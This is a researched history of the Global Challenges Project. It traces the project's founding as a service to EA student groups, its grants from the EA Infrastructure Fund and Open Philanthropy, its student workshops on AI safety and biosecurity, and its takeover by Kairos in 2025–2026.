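# The Global Challenges Project: its founding, its organizers and its student workshops

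## The founding team and its work for student groups, 2021–2022: what funders' reports record

The Global Challenges Project (GCP) runs three-day workshops that introduce university students to AI safety and biosecurity. Kairos, a nonprofit that trains and recruits people for AI safety, took over the project in late 2025 and runs it in 2026.

GCP grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and take the most effective ways of doing good. Some work on global poverty or farm animal welfare. Others prioritize existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, and many of them worry most about advanced AI and pandemics. AI safety is technical research or policy work to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Biosecurity is work to prevent or limit pandemics and other biological harm, natural or deliberate.

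Most public information about GCP's first two years comes from the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), its first known funder. The fund makes grants to people and organizations that aim to grow or improve the EA community. A committee of fund managers decides on applications and then publishes a report on the grants. The fund's donors include Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that recommended $4,929,000 for the fund to pass on and later also supported GCP directly.

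In *May 2021* (2021), the report on that spring's grants, the EA Infrastructure Fund's managers called university groups historically one of the most important sources of highly engaged members of the movement, and they saw much untapped potential for growth. A student group usually offers an introductory fellowship (a short course of readings and discussion), and often talks, dinners, career advice and retreats as well. It can grow quickly on little money. In *September-December 2021*, Daniel, Hutchinson and colleagues (2022) described two part-time organizers at Georgia Tech who started a group on grants of $5,760 and $3,000. Their introductory fellowship had 34 members in the autumn of 2021, and they received 145 applications for their programs the following spring.

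### The founders and their first grants

The EA Infrastructure Fund gave Emma Abele, James Aung, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight the $84,000 grant that started GCP in spring 2021. Most of it was for twelve months of salaries. Abele and Aung were to work full-time and Forristal and Sleight half-time, the equivalent of three full-time staff at no more than $28,000 each. Abele and Aung received a second grant, of $55,200, so that organizers of university groups could spend the summer together in Oxford.

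The stated purpose of the larger grant was "developing resources and programs to encourage university students to pursue highly impactful careers". Neither grant's description mentions AI, pandemics or extinction. Workshops appear only as material that the team might write for student groups to run themselves. GCP's funders supported it as a service to student groups, though its present workshops could easily suggest that it began as a project on existential risk.

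Abele and Aung had each led one of those groups. Abele started the one at Brown University, and had also worked on EA Virtual Programs, done some research on cultivated meat and volunteered for ALLFED, which works on feeding people after a global catastrophe. Abele's undated profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, describes GCP as "a new meta EA org". In the movement, "meta" refers to work that supports other people's work.

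One of Abele's earlier projects looks like a small precursor to GCP. In a forum post, *What are some EA projects for students to do*, Abele asked for projects that undergraduates could complete in a few months, at about five hours a week, after finishing an introductory fellowship. Each project had to help students gain useful experience or test whether a career suited them, with little risk of accidental harm. Brown Effective Altruism ran a program of such projects in spring 2021, with students from ten institutions, including Harvard, Stanford, MIT and Waterloo. This is probably the intercollegiate program that the EAIF's managers counted in Abele's favour.

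Aung led Oxford University Effective Altruism, whose stated main goals were helping students into high-impact careers and providing "a lively and fun social atmosphere". Aung had also helped develop a mentoring program for students choosing careers. The career work in the first grant's purpose therefore continued what both leaders had already been doing.

Buck Shlegeris, the fund manager who assessed the application, based his case mainly on these two people. He found them energetic and entrepreneurial, had been impressed by their judgment in conversation, and had heard good things about them from others. He wrote that their groups were generally understood to be among the most successful in the movement. He wrote less about the half-time members, mentioning only that Forristal would travel around giving introductory talks.

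Shlegeris defended the grant against the objection that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a central organization of the movement, was already supporting university groups and was hiring someone to do more of it. He argued that student groups were too important to leave to a single attempt. He wanted many projects trying to serve them at once, whether by providing speakers, ready-made events or help for the organizers. On this view, the new team could be worth a year's funding without doing better than CEA, because trying a second approach was a useful experiment.

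Shlegeris decided in advance how he would judge the experiment. If the team applied for renewal, he would try to find out whether people who ran student groups had found the team particularly helpful, and he would check the quality of any content it had produced. Both tests measure the team's service to organizers, not whether any student went on to a different career, which was the purpose of the grant.

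### The summer in Oxford

The Oxford summer was the team's first large undertaking. Abele and Aung were to run it, and about ten student-group organizers were to live together for the summer. The grant would cover travel and stipends. Shlegeris expected the organizers to get to know one another and trade ideas about running groups well. A few came from groups that were not yet well established, and he thought those groups would be noticeably more likely to succeed if their leaders spent a summer with experienced organizers.

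The EAIF also paid $25,000 for Jake McKinnon to go and live with the organizers, according to *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021). It based the grant on McKinnon's record of helping people like them understand EA ideas more deeply. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* (2021), a Stanford organizer thanked McKinnon for the motivation to put community building first, which gives that record some independent support.

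The program ran about $10,000 over budget, and the EAIF covered the difference. Including this and McKinnon's grant, the fund spent roughly $90,000 on the summer, or about $9,000 for each of ten organizers, not counting the salaries of Abele and Aung.

Shlegeris wrote in the May-August report that there was "solid evidence that the summer program produced a lot of value", and he gave this as a reason for a further $105,318 to the team. But he did not describe the evidence. He gave no survey results for the Oxford program, no count of groups that improved and no comments from participants. On the same page, he did explain why he thought a summer research program in Cambridge had gone well, citing "survey data and my rough sense of the fellows". He may well have asked the Oxford organizers, as his own test required, but the published record does not include any answers they gave.

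### A new name and a wider range of work

The team had no name in the spring 2021 report. The next report, with a payout date of November 8, 2021, called it the Student Career Team, and Daniel and colleagues later listed it as "Global Challenges Project (previously Student Career Team)". Their report has a payout date of January 31, 2022, but they compare the fund's acceptance rate with the rate over the following four months, so they cannot have finished it before about May. GCP released a guide under the new name on April 7, 2022, so the team most likely changed its name between November 2021 and April 2022.

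Daniel and colleagues named Abele, Aung and Sleight as leaders but left out Forristal, the fourth founder, without explaining why. The managers put GCP first among the highlights of the period and awarded it $174,000, their largest reported grant to the team.

Part of the money still paid GCP's core team, but part now went to salaries and expenses at university groups that GCP itself managed. The founders had begun by offering help to organizers who ran their own groups. By the end of 2021 they were also responsible for some groups themselves, though the managers did not say which ones or how many.

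GCP had also taken on EA Books Direct, which gave away books on the movement's ideas. Shlegeris had already argued for free books in the spring 2021 report, when discussing another grant, to the movement's Czech association. He noted that 23% of respondents to the 2020 EA Survey named books as important to their involvement, and that someone who finishes a book has spent far longer with the ideas than someone who watches a video. The survey reached people who had joined the movement, so it cannot show how many people read a free book and lost interest.

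According to a machine-written abstract, the Global Challenges Project's *Guide to running a retreat/summit* (2022) covered organizing an event from start to finish: choosing a date, finding a venue, handling applications, deciding the guest list, arranging transport, planning the program and writing to attendees. It also gave time estimates for each phase and advice on securing funding. An online handbook listed the guide under packaged programs. This was very close to what Shlegeris had hoped for in 2021, when he wrote of content for events that student groups could run.

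Two small pieces of evidence from outside the team suggest that other organizers and CEA itself thought GCP worth consulting. According to the grant listings on Longterm Wiki, the EAIF gave about $1,800 in July 2022 to the group at Georgetown University so that its people could spend a week or two in Oxford and discuss project ideas with CEA and GCP. *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, a review of 15 retreats that CEA had helped to fund, drew on a meeting with GCP as well as on interviews and feedback surveys.

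The managers continued to describe GCP's work in terms of student groups, though the founders' own priorities may have been changing. In one forum comment, Abele said that outreach at Brown did better when it began with careers or longtermism (the view that the long-run future deserves great moral weight) than with "GiveWell style EA", which centres on giving to effective charities. In another, Abele ranked reducing the risk from AI as the highest priority, having earlier put factory farming first and, at another time, biological risk. The comments are undated on the profile, so they don't show when GCP's leaders began to think of changing its subject, but the later choice of AI safety and biosecurity would not have been surprising for Abele.

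### How much the EAIF gave, and how far its reports can be trusted

The fund's reports contain four grants to the team:

| Payout date on the report | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2021 | Abele, Aung, Forristal and Sleight | $84,000 | A year's salaries |
| April 2, 2021 | Abele and Aung | $55,200 | The Oxford summer |
| November 8, 2021 | Student Career Team | $105,318 | Expansion, and the overrun in Oxford |
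| January 31, 2022 | Global Challenges Project | $174,000 | Managed student groups; pay for the core team |

These grants total $418,518. Including McKinnon's $25,000 would raise the total to $443,518, but that money went to McKinnon, not the team. The total is a minimum for the founding period because the series of reports only covers grants made through December 2021. Daniel and colleagues expected their report to be the last in the familiar form, and any EAIF grant to GCP later in 2022 would add to the total. Open Philanthropy separately recommended $687,589 for GCP's work, including a summer program for group leaders and a mentorship program.

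The fund's managers give two different dates for the start of their support. The first two grants have a payout date of April 2, 2021, but Daniel and colleagues later wrote that they first funded the team in May 2021. They probably took that month from the title of the first report.

These reports are very strong evidence for names, sums and intentions. The EA Infrastructure Fund provided the money and sent its reports to grantees before publishing them, so errors about who was on the team or what the money was for had a fair chance of being caught. The same practice makes the reports a poor source of bad news. The fund told applicants that it considered their preferences when deciding what to include, and that they could ask for less detail.

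The reports also became less detailed over time. The first, which the managers called unusually thorough, has several paragraphs on the team. For the next round, Daniel and colleagues wrote less, explaining that writing took time away from assessing grants, and included only two sentences on the Student Career Team. The reports therefore describe the founders' plans in more detail than their results.

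The decision to renew is weaker evidence of the team's success than it may seem, because the fund accepted a large share of applications. In spring 2021 it made 26 grants from 58 applications, excluding those it rejected at once. Its acceptance rate was 71% over the summer and 78.5% from September to December, a rise that the managers attributed mostly to a larger share of applications from university groups. Max Daniel, another of the managers, said after the first round that he was unsure where the bar should be and could imagine a reasonable fund making fewer than five grants. The fund listed GCP first among its highlights, which shows real enthusiasm, but its managers had chosen to fund the team in the first place, and its reports include no outside assessment of the results.

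### The dispute over student outreach

While GCP was expanding its services, people in the movement were arguing over whether the movement's student groups recruited in a good way. Theo Hawking's *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* appeared in May 2022 and drew 132 comments. The EA Forum's *Effective altruism groups* lists it among the posts on the subject. Retreats, for which GCP had just published its guide, became a point of dispute.

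Trevor Levin (2022), in *University Groups Should Do More Retreats*, argued that retreats change people's plans. Students in a classroom treat ideas as something to discuss, Levin wrote, whereas a weekend away, with long conversations and time to reflect, leads them to ask what they should do with their own lives. Levin guessed, without much confidence, that 5–10% of attendees made a major change in their priorities. Another organizer, posting as michaelchen, replied that retreats had brought plenty of new connections but no greater motivation, and asked whether a series of walks on campus might achieve much the same with less effort. GCP's guide was announced in the same discussion the day after Levin's post, and Levin added it to the list of resources.

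In August 2023 Levin withdrew the argument. Retreats had cost more than expected, and a critical post, *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, had persuaded Levin that retreats played a part in the groups' problems. Levin now thought university groups should mainly encourage people to learn a lot and become excellent at things the world needs.

Others thought the criticism was too sweeping. Madhav Malhotra, apparently answering the same post, asked which groups its author had spoken to. Malhotra's own group helped students with projects such as a cheap air purifier. It ran no introductory fellowship, did not try to turn students into EA members, held no discussions in which an organizer could push AI safety on them, and paid nobody a salary.

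That defence does not apply easily to GCP, because the EAIF's money paid salaries at the groups GCP managed and introductory talks were part of the team's plan from the start. GCP's work was therefore the kind of outreach the critics had in mind, though this does not show that its organizers pressed anyone. Levin's change of mind was about general-purpose retreats, not GCP's guide. Levin still thought groups should consider retreats for a specific audience on a subject that suited it, such as one where people early in their careers who want to work on AI policy could meet practitioners in Washington. Levin suggested that "workshop" was a better word for these events.

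## The student workshops and the people who ran them, 2022–2025: notices, job advertisements and attendees' accounts

In early 2022 GCP was still planning events for people who ran student groups, rather than for students in general. According to CEA's *EA Groups Feb 2022 Newsletter* (2022), GCP would hold a free three-night summit for organizers in the UK from April 18 to 21, just after an EA conference in London. GCP hoped to help them run their groups better and advance their career plans. It had few places and would give them to those it thought would benefit most. CEA was a partner in the summit, although the EAIF had first funded the team partly as an alternative to CEA's support for student groups.

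CEA already called the team the Global Challenges Project in this newsletter, so the name changed between about November 2021 and February 2022.

GCP was also looking for up to ten interns to work on its community-building projects that summer. They could start in Oxford in June and later move to Berkeley with the team, or start in Berkeley in July. All would finish by September 9. GCP had spent its first summer in Oxford but planned to spend much of its second in Berkeley, where it would announce its earliest known student workshop.

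### The Thanksgiving workshop

In a notice headed *Global Challenges Project*, the team invited students interested in effective altruism to spend three days of their Thanksgiving break in Berkeley and "think seriously about existential risk". They would examine the arguments about existential risk from AI and biotechnology and meet professionals from both fields. The workshop was free, and GCP offered help with travel. Students no longer had to run a group, or even belong to one, to take part in a GCP event.

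GCP gave an application deadline of October 23 but no year. The year was most likely 2022. The EAIF was still calling the team the Student Career Team in November 2021, and GCP was charging for its workshops by 2025. Between those years, October 23 fell on a Sunday only in 2022, and Sunday was the day GCP later chose for a December 2024 workshop's deadline and for all five deadlines it published for its 2025 workshops. The team's plan to be in Berkeley from the summer of 2022 also fits, but 2023 remains possible.

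GCP may have run student workshops before this one. But CEA's newsletter listed only the summit and the internships among the team's plans for the spring and summer of 2022, so GCP probably arranged any earlier workshop after February.

The same newsletter included a suggestion from Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, that people could simplify their case for EA by focusing on the claim that AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction this century, or that biological risks have at least a 0.1% chance. Someone who accepts either figure has a reason to care about the problem without working through EA's arguments about how to compare charities or causes. The Thanksgiving workshop covered the same two risks. The idea was clearly circulating among organizers when the team was planning its year, though there is no sign that GCP took it from Nanda.

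### What the Open Philanthropy grants show about the change

Open Philanthropy made three known grants to GCP. It recommended the first, of $687,589, for "a number of projects" in EA community building, including the summer program for group leaders and mentoring for newer members. In March 2024 it recommended $441,000 for student workshops on reducing risks from AI and biotechnology, and in November 2024 another $496,000 for student workshops on AI safety and biosecurity. The description of the first grant has no date, but when Open Philanthropy recommended the second, it dated its earlier support to March 2023.

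The three grants total $1,624,589, nearly four times what the EAIF is known to have given the team. Open Philanthropy assigned $937,000 of this, or 58%, to workshops.

Workshops may have become GCP's main activity roughly between March 2023 and March 2024, as these descriptions suggest, but GCP probably began running them earlier. The Thanksgiving workshop most likely took place four months before the first grant, whose description doesn't mention workshops. That grant could still have paid for them, since Open Philanthropy gave the summer program and the mentoring only as examples.

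The wording also depends on the funder's categories. Open Philanthropy placed the March 2024 grant in a focus area called "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends, lists the same grant under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building". So the change in wording from "risks from AI and biotechnology" in March 2024 to "AI safety and biosecurity" in November is weak evidence that GCP changed what it taught.

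GCP seems to have changed how it advertised the workshops around that time. In its October newsletter, Effective Altruism Turkey (2024) announced an existential risk workshop in Oxford from December 6 to 9, with financial support and visa sponsorship for those accepted. By December 10, GCP was advertising its next workshops as about AI safety and biosecurity, in a notice that did not use the term "existential risk". A student can be interested in either field without believing that humanity might go extinct, so the new description may have appealed to more people.

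The change was most likely gradual. GCP worked mainly for organizers until 2022, then supported them while also running workshops for perhaps a year or more, and by March 2024 had a funder paying specifically for workshops.

There may have been other money in the period of overlap. Longterm Wiki's *Global Challenges Project* has two identical entries for a $50,000 grant in July 2022, with no funder shown. They could be one grant listed twice, which would raise the total by $50,000, or two grants, which would raise it by $100,000.

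### The founders' departure and their successors

Emma Abele moved to METR, a nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do and whether they could be dangerous, in the month of the first Open Philanthropy grant. An older version of METR's staff profile *Emma Abele* lists Abele as Executive Director and gives March 2023 as the date Abele joined as Chief of Staff. METR was then still a project within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and METR credits Abele in the newer version of the profile with helping to make it independent. Abele has been on leave since February 2025 but still advises METR and sits on its board.

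METR does not mention GCP in either version. It describes Abele's earlier background as "fluid mechanics and education of large-scale societal challenges", and the second part presumably refers to GCP and the student groups. Abele could have kept a part-time role at GCP for a while, or left some time before March 2023. But Abele is unlikely to have still been running the project day to day after starting that job, so Open Philanthropy's largest grant to GCP probably arrived as the team was losing one of its leaders, or soon after.

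It is unclear when James Aung, Bella Forristal and Henry Sleight left. Forristal was already missing from the EAIF's list of leaders in early 2022.

Much less public information is available about their successors. In December 2024 the EA Forum account LNE posted GCP's program for the following year, referring to the workshops "we" had planned. A commenter, Anto Boetsch, addressed the author as Liam. Liam was therefore almost certainly on the GCP team at the time, but the post gives no surname or job title. In the summer of 2025 GCP advertised for someone to work under its Director, whom it did not name. Kairos later wrote only that GCP's "former leadership" had accepted other opportunities. Liam may have been the Director or a colleague, and it is also unclear who led the project between Abele's departure and the end of 2024.

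This is partly because the project's funding changed. The EAIF's managers had written about the founders at length, whereas Open Philanthropy published two or three sentences on each of its grants and named nobody. The notices and advertisements were for people deciding whether to apply, who mostly needed to know the dates, cost and work involved.

### The program for 2025

*Apply to attend a Global Challenges Project workshop in 2025!* (LNE, 2024) gives the fullest description of the workshops. It announced three workshops in Oxford, two in Boston and one in Berkeley. All those with dates ran from a Friday to a Monday.

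Each student paid $35, which included catered meals and on-site accommodation. Global Challenges Project's *AI Safety and Biosecurity Workshop*, a listing for an Oxford workshop, gives attendance as 20 to 35 students, so tickets would bring in between $700 and $1,225 per workshop. Open Philanthropy did not state what period its November 2024 grant was for. If the grant was meant to cover only the six workshops planned for 2025, it came to about $83,000 per workshop, or between $2,400 and $4,100 per student. The real figure could be quite different, but donors were clearly paying nearly all of the cost.

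GCP offered travel support to people who could not otherwise attend, depending on their region. Applicants from North and South America could request it for Boston, those from Europe, Africa and Oceania for Oxford, and those from the Americas and Oceania for Berkeley. Asia was not listed for any of these workshops, and GCP gave no reason. A student in India or Singapore could apparently apply, but would have had to pay for the flight some other way.

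Applicants had to be at least 18 and to have shown some interest in the two subjects. LNE described three kinds of student who might be a good fit:

- those who thought the fields worth serious consideration but were unsure how high a priority they should be;
- those who had read introductory material on EA, AI safety or biosecurity and wanted to discuss what to do next;
- those who already wanted to contribute and were planning a career around it.

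This is a wider audience than the specialized one for which Trevor Levin still recommended retreats, but all three descriptions assume that the student takes the risks seriously. LNE wrote that the workshops would help students "determine where they stand on these issues", but a student who had studied the arguments and thought them mistaken would not obviously fit any of the three descriptions.

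The application took 15 to 30 minutes. GCP told applicants that it was looking for people who might benefit most at their current stage, much the same standard it had announced for the organizers' summit in 2022. It also told them that a rejection did not mean they should stop exploring the fields. GCP gave everyone it accepted reading to do beforehand, so that students with different backgrounds would all know the basics when they arrived.

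At the workshop, GCP staff presented overviews of the two fields and led sessions and activities on career questions. Professionals came as guest speakers, and staff arranged one-on-one conversations between them and the students. The workshop also included social activities. Staff had to be on site from 9 a.m. on Friday until 10 a.m. on Monday, and their working days ran from 8 a.m. to 10 p.m.

### How GCP staffed a workshop

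In *Events Associate*, the Global Challenges Project (GCP) advertised for a part-time contractor to start on September 1, 2025. The pay was $4,000 to $5,000 per workshop, depending on experience. GCP would cover travel to the US and UK, and the rest of the work was remote. Applicants did not need experience in this kind of work, but GCP wanted people interested in AI safety or biosecurity and motivated "to put effective altruism principles into practice". It would give promising candidates a work test and an interview.

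The advertisement has an estimate of the hours for each task before a workshop:

| Task | Estimated hours |
|---|---|
| Reading applications, interviewing and choosing attendees | 30 |
| Writing to applicants | 4 |
| Allocating travel support | 2 |
| Outreach to student groups and other networks | 3 |
| Overseeing logistics | 4 |
| Meetings with the Director and the team | 4 |

Selecting attendees takes up 30 of the 47 hours. GCP planned to train the associate to do this and then gradually hand over the whole review, so a new contractor with no relevant experience could have ended up deciding who got in. GCP did not explain in the advertisement how it judged students, beyond wanting "a strong cohort".

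The itemized estimates do not fit the rest of the advertisement very well. GCP also described the job as 10 to 20 hours a week before each workshop. The associate would start less than seven weeks before the October workshop, which gives about 65 to 130 hours of preparation. Three 14-hour days on site would add 42 hours. The pay is roughly $45 to $56 an hour based on the itemized estimates, but could be as low as $23 based on the weekly hours.

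During the workshop, the associate would spend half the time presenting, a quarter with the students and a quarter on operations. The presenting would mainly cover the activities and the sessions that GCP considered most important, apart from the opening session. The associate could also choose to present an overview of AI safety or biosecurity. In the time with students, the associate would ask about their uncertainties, suggest resources and next steps, and introduce them to guests who might help. The team was probably very small, since one person would choose the students, teach them, advise them on their careers and help set up the rooms.

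GCP still relied on student groups, which it had started out supporting, to help fill its workshops. The associate was to contact EA university groups and other networks to find "high-potential students".

### One student's account

The group at Williams College, in western Massachusetts, was one of those that sent students. In *Apply for Global Challenges Project's fall workshop in Boston by Sep 8*, Wyatt Smith described going to a workshop in January with three others and urged members of the group to apply for the next one. Smith wrote of getting to know "many lovely, accomplished people from around the world" and of a weekend of fascinating group and one-to-one conversations. Four experts presented their research and stayed for hours to talk. Smith also praised the event's organization and the vegan food.

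Smith was trying to persuade members of the group to attend, and hoped that enough of them would go to share cars again. The deadline came before the group's first dinner of the year, so Smith joked that there would be no chance to give them the "hard sell" in person. A student who had found the workshop dull or felt pushed toward a particular career would have had little reason to write such a post, so the praise is weak evidence of how the average attendee felt. The practical details are more useful because Smith had no obvious reason to invent them. The four experts and the long conversations match what GCP promised, and the workshop was Smith's first contact with EA outside Williams, which suggests it reached at least some people who were fairly new to the movement.

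Smith did not mention any change of mind about AI or pandemics, or any new career plan. GCP's stated aims included helping students explore careers in the two fields, but a student could enjoy a weekend with interesting people without making much progress on that. Finding out how often the workshops changed what people did would require a follow-up some months later, with students who had enjoyed the workshop and students who had not.

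### Which of the six workshops took place

Smith's post has no year but most likely dates from 2025. GCP had scheduled a Boston workshop for that January, and the date of the next workshop, "the weekend of October 18th", fits the revised dates in the Events Associate advertisement. The post could also date from 2024, when October 18 was a Friday and September 8 was a Sunday, the team's usual day for deadlines. In that case, Smith attended an earlier January workshop, and the post is not evidence about the 2025 program.

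| Place | Dates announced in December 2024 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | January 17–20 | Smith probably attended |
| Oxford | March 28–31 | No known account |
| Oxford | July 11–14 | No known account |
| Boston | October 10–13 | Moved to October 17–20; no known account of the event |
| Berkeley | November, dates to be set | No sign that GCP set a date |
| Oxford | December 19–22 | Very unlikely to have taken place |

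The lack of accounts of the March and July workshops is little reason to doubt that they took place, since GCP was recruiting for more workshops in the summer and few students write publicly about a weekend event. One listing gives August 1, 2025 as the deadline for a workshop in Oxford. That date fits neither the July workshop, which was earlier, nor the December one, whose deadline was more than three months later. It was probably a mistake or a placeholder, because GCP called the October workshop in Boston its next one in the Events Associate advertisement.

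Kairos paused the program when it took over in late 2025, which almost certainly ruled out the last workshop, in Oxford in December, and probably the one before it, in Berkeley in November. GCP does not seem to have expected this when it advertised the associate job that summer. The first contract was for only two months, enough to cover the October workshop, but GCP offered a possible renewal for another twelve and expected to run about six workshops a year.

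## The transfer to Kairos and the programme in 2026: the new operator's statements

Kairos began in mid-2024 by starting and supporting AI safety groups at universities. Neav Topaz, a co-founder, and Agustín Covarrubias co-direct it. Covarrubias previously led CEA's support for AI safety groups and worked as a software engineer at Rethink Priorities, a research organization. GCP, which began partly as an alternative to CEA's work with student groups, now has a co-director who used to do part of that work.

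In October 2025, shortly before the takeover, Kairos listed three main programs. SPAR pairs newcomers with AI safety researchers, who supervise them remotely on three-month projects. The Pathfinder Fellowship gives money and mentoring to organizers of university AI safety groups, and the OASIS workshops bring the strongest of those organizers to the San Francisco Bay Area. Kairos was already doing for AI safety groups much of what GCP's founders had set out to do for EA groups. It had no in-person program for students who did not run a group.

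### The handover

Kairos announced the takeover and its search for a new GCP director in a forum post by Topaz, Covarrubias and Rebecca Baron. They most likely published it in November 2025. On Topaz's forum profile, the announcement falls between a post from October 7 and an invitation to an event on December 13, and the rounded age shown for the announcement fits November best.

The only reason given for the transfer was that GCP's leaders had accepted other opportunities. Kairos was taking on the programme "to ensure GCP can continue running", which suggests that GCP might otherwise have closed. Workshops would stop for a "brief hiatus" and probably resume in March or April 2026.

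In its September 2026 statement, *Kairos has raised $50M to build talent infrastructure for AI safety*, Kairos wrote that it had taken over GCP "earlier this year", as one of the first steps in a strategy it adopted in February. However, it had announced the takeover months before February, so the strategy cannot have been the original reason for it. "Earlier this year" may refer to when Kairos began running the program.

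In the handover post, Topaz and colleagues valued GCP especially as a way for generalists to enter the field, meaning people who manage programs, run organizations and recruit staff rather than do research. In April 2026, Kairos' *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* made the case for generalists in full. It estimated that about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, while about seven programs for other kinds of work would train around 300. Employers told Kairos that an advertisement for a non-research job often drew hundreds of applications but at most five from people who met the main requirements. Kairos did not count GCP among the non-research programs, presumably because a long weekend is too short to train anyone for such a job. GCP could still help by interesting people in the work before they apply for longer training.

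### The search for a director

None of GCP's leaders seems to have moved to Kairos with the program, so Kairos advertised for a director. Kairos' *Director of Global Challenges Project* (2025) lists a salary of $90,000 to $150,000 a year, an application deadline of December 14 and a start in January. The job was remote, but the director would travel every month or two, usually for five or six days, mostly in the US and UK.

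The director would be the main person on site at the workshops and give the introductory talks on both AI safety and biosecurity. The workshops first covered general ideas such as scope sensitivity, which means caring more about a problem when it affects more people, and then gave each subject its own day. Kairos wanted candidates with a strong understanding of the case for AI safety, but asked only for "at least some baseline familiarity with biosecurity". Students could therefore hear a better-informed introduction to AI safety than to biosecurity, unless the guest speakers added expertise in biosecurity.

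The director would also recruit, interview and choose the students, while contractors booked venues and arranged catering. GCP's previous leaders had planned to hand the review of applications to a part-time contractor. Kairos also expected the director to lead the OASIS workshops and help with SPAR and Pathfinder.

It is unclear whom Kairos appointed as director. Its September statement did not name one, nor did the job advertisements it published around June and in September 2026. In January, when the director was supposed to start, Kairos had three staff. If the three people who wrote the handover post were all on the staff, nobody new had arrived by then.

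### The workshops of 2026

The first workshop under Kairos with a known date was in Oxford from June 19 to 22, at least two months after the planned restart. *AI Safety Events & Training* (2026), a weekly newsletter from the directory AISafety.com, listed it on May 14 and included no other new GCP workshop between March 12 and June 12. Kairos could have announced a spring workshop before March, but the Oxford workshop was probably its first. It came eight months after the October 2025 workshop in Boston, probably the last under GCP's old leaders.

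Kairos gave no public reason for the delay. A late start by the director may explain it, since Kairos had been willing to hire someone who could work only 20 hours a week until sometime between April and June.

Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised the Oxford workshop to university students interested in AI safety, governance and biosecurity. Applications closed on May 21, and Kairos might briefly interview some applicants. According to the newsletter, Kairos would provide travel, accommodation and meals. In 2025, students had paid $35, and only those from certain regions could request help with travel. Kairos may have made the workshops free and dropped the regional limits, but the newsletter's one-line description could easily have left out conditions.

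No later GCP workshop in 2026 has a known date. Kairos wrote in September that it expected to have run six in-person workshops between June and November, each with about 30 people, a typical size for GCP's earlier workshops. That makes about 180 places in total. The count covers all of Kairos's workshops, so some of the six may have been OASIS workshops for organizers.

Before the takeover, GCP had expected to run about six workshops a year. Kairos was running them at twice that rate if all six of the 2026 workshops were GCP's, and at the same rate if only three were.

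Not every three-day workshop connected with Kairos is a GCP workshop. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* (2026) describes projects from the Generator Residency, a three-month program that Kairos runs with Constellation, an AI safety research center in Berkeley. Two residents, Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton, were organizing a three-day workshop for experienced professionals who might move into AI safety.

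### The $50 million grant and the new Workshops team

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Kairos $50 million for two years. This is about 31 times its three known grants to GCP combined, but it pays for the whole organization, and Kairos did not say how much would go to GCP. If a workshop still costs roughly $83,000, as the November 2024 grant suggests, six would cost about $500,000, or 1% of the total. University groups are getting much more, as Kairos' *Head of Groups* (2026) puts their funding at $9.5 million over the next two years.

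Kairos grew quickly even before it announced the money. It had three staff in January, seven around June, when it published the advertisement *Generalist (Talent Ops)* (2026), and twelve by September. In the advertisement, it planned to have up to 20 staff by the end of 2027, but by September it was aiming for 18 by the end of 2026.

Some of the new staff will form a Workshops team. Kairos plans workshops for mid-career people, people interested in biosecurity and narrower audiences. It advertised for a GCP Program Manager to build these as GCP "expands into a full portfolio", and for a generalist to handle outreach and venues and help run the events. The manager's base salary starts at $140,000, near the top of the director's range less than a year earlier. GCP has been for students since its first months, and these plans could change that more than the handover did.

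The program's name may also change, as Kairos promised new brands for its individual programs within weeks of the September statement. The *Opportunities Board* still called the program the Global Challenges Project in an advertisement with a deadline of September 25, and no new name is known.

One reader of the statement worried that Kairos was taking on too many new projects, and guessed that it was overestimating how clear each one's measures of success were. The concern seems reasonable for GCP, whose measures of success have never been very clear.

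### Cost and effect compared with SPAR

In the handover post, Topaz and colleagues wrote that GCP cost about as much per participant as SPAR, and that they believed its effect on participants was "within an order of magnitude of SPAR's".

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the claim, read literally, allows GCP to be anywhere from a tenth as effective as SPAR to ten times as effective. Suppose that both programs cost $3,000 per participant, a plausible figure for GCP, and that 10 of every 100 SPAR participants go on to a career in AI safety that they would not otherwise have had. The 10-in-100 figure is invented for the example.

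| Program | Career changes per 100 participants | Cost per career change |
|---|---|---|
| GCP, a tenth as effective as SPAR | 1 | $300,000 |
| SPAR | 10 | $30,000 |
| GCP, ten times as effective as SPAR | 100 | $3,000 |

Topaz and colleagues probably meant only that GCP might be less effective than SPAR, but by no more than a factor of ten. That would put the cost of a career change between $30,000 and $300,000, a range wide enough that a donor could accept the lower figure but not the higher one.

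The claim about cost is more precise, but Kairos gave no dollar figures for either program. It may have counted only money and left out participants' time, which is three months in SPAR and three days in GCP. Including that time would make the comparison more favorable to GCP. The costs have probably changed since 2025. Kairos has decided to stop keeping SPAR's variable costs low and to hire more staff for it, and it may now be paying more of GCP students' expenses.

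When Kairos made these comparisons, it had not yet run a GCP workshop. It referred to "the data we've seen", presumably from the previous leaders, but did not publish any of it.

### The stronger claim of September 2026

By September, Kairos was calling short, in-person workshops "among the most effective talent interventions in the ecosystem". It said they seemed to be the best way it knew to move people who had already encountered AI safety ideas into full-time work.

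At the handover, Kairos had valued GCP as an entry point. A workshop could be good at interesting people in a field for the first time but poor at persuading those already interested to change jobs, or the reverse. Kairos wrote that it had come to its new view "in taking over GCP", but its own workshops had most likely been running for only about three months. Many of the attendees were students, who would usually have to finish a degree before starting full-time work. Kairos may have drawn on records of earlier attendees, but it has not published those either.

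Kairos wrote that the most promising people in its programs now took about five to nine months to start having an impact, compared with its earlier estimate of one to three years. This group was perhaps the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, and Kairos gave no figure for GCP. One of its examples of faster moves was people dropping out of university to work on AI safety, which it called highly risky. It did not say whether any of them had attended GCP.

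### The count of 80 people in AI safety jobs

Kairos also reported that around 80 people had taken full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after participating in its programs. To find them, it went through its past program data and had an AI agent search for people now working in the field. Its staff then checked by hand that each job existed and that the employer met what Kairos called a relatively high bar for work on AI safety or policy.

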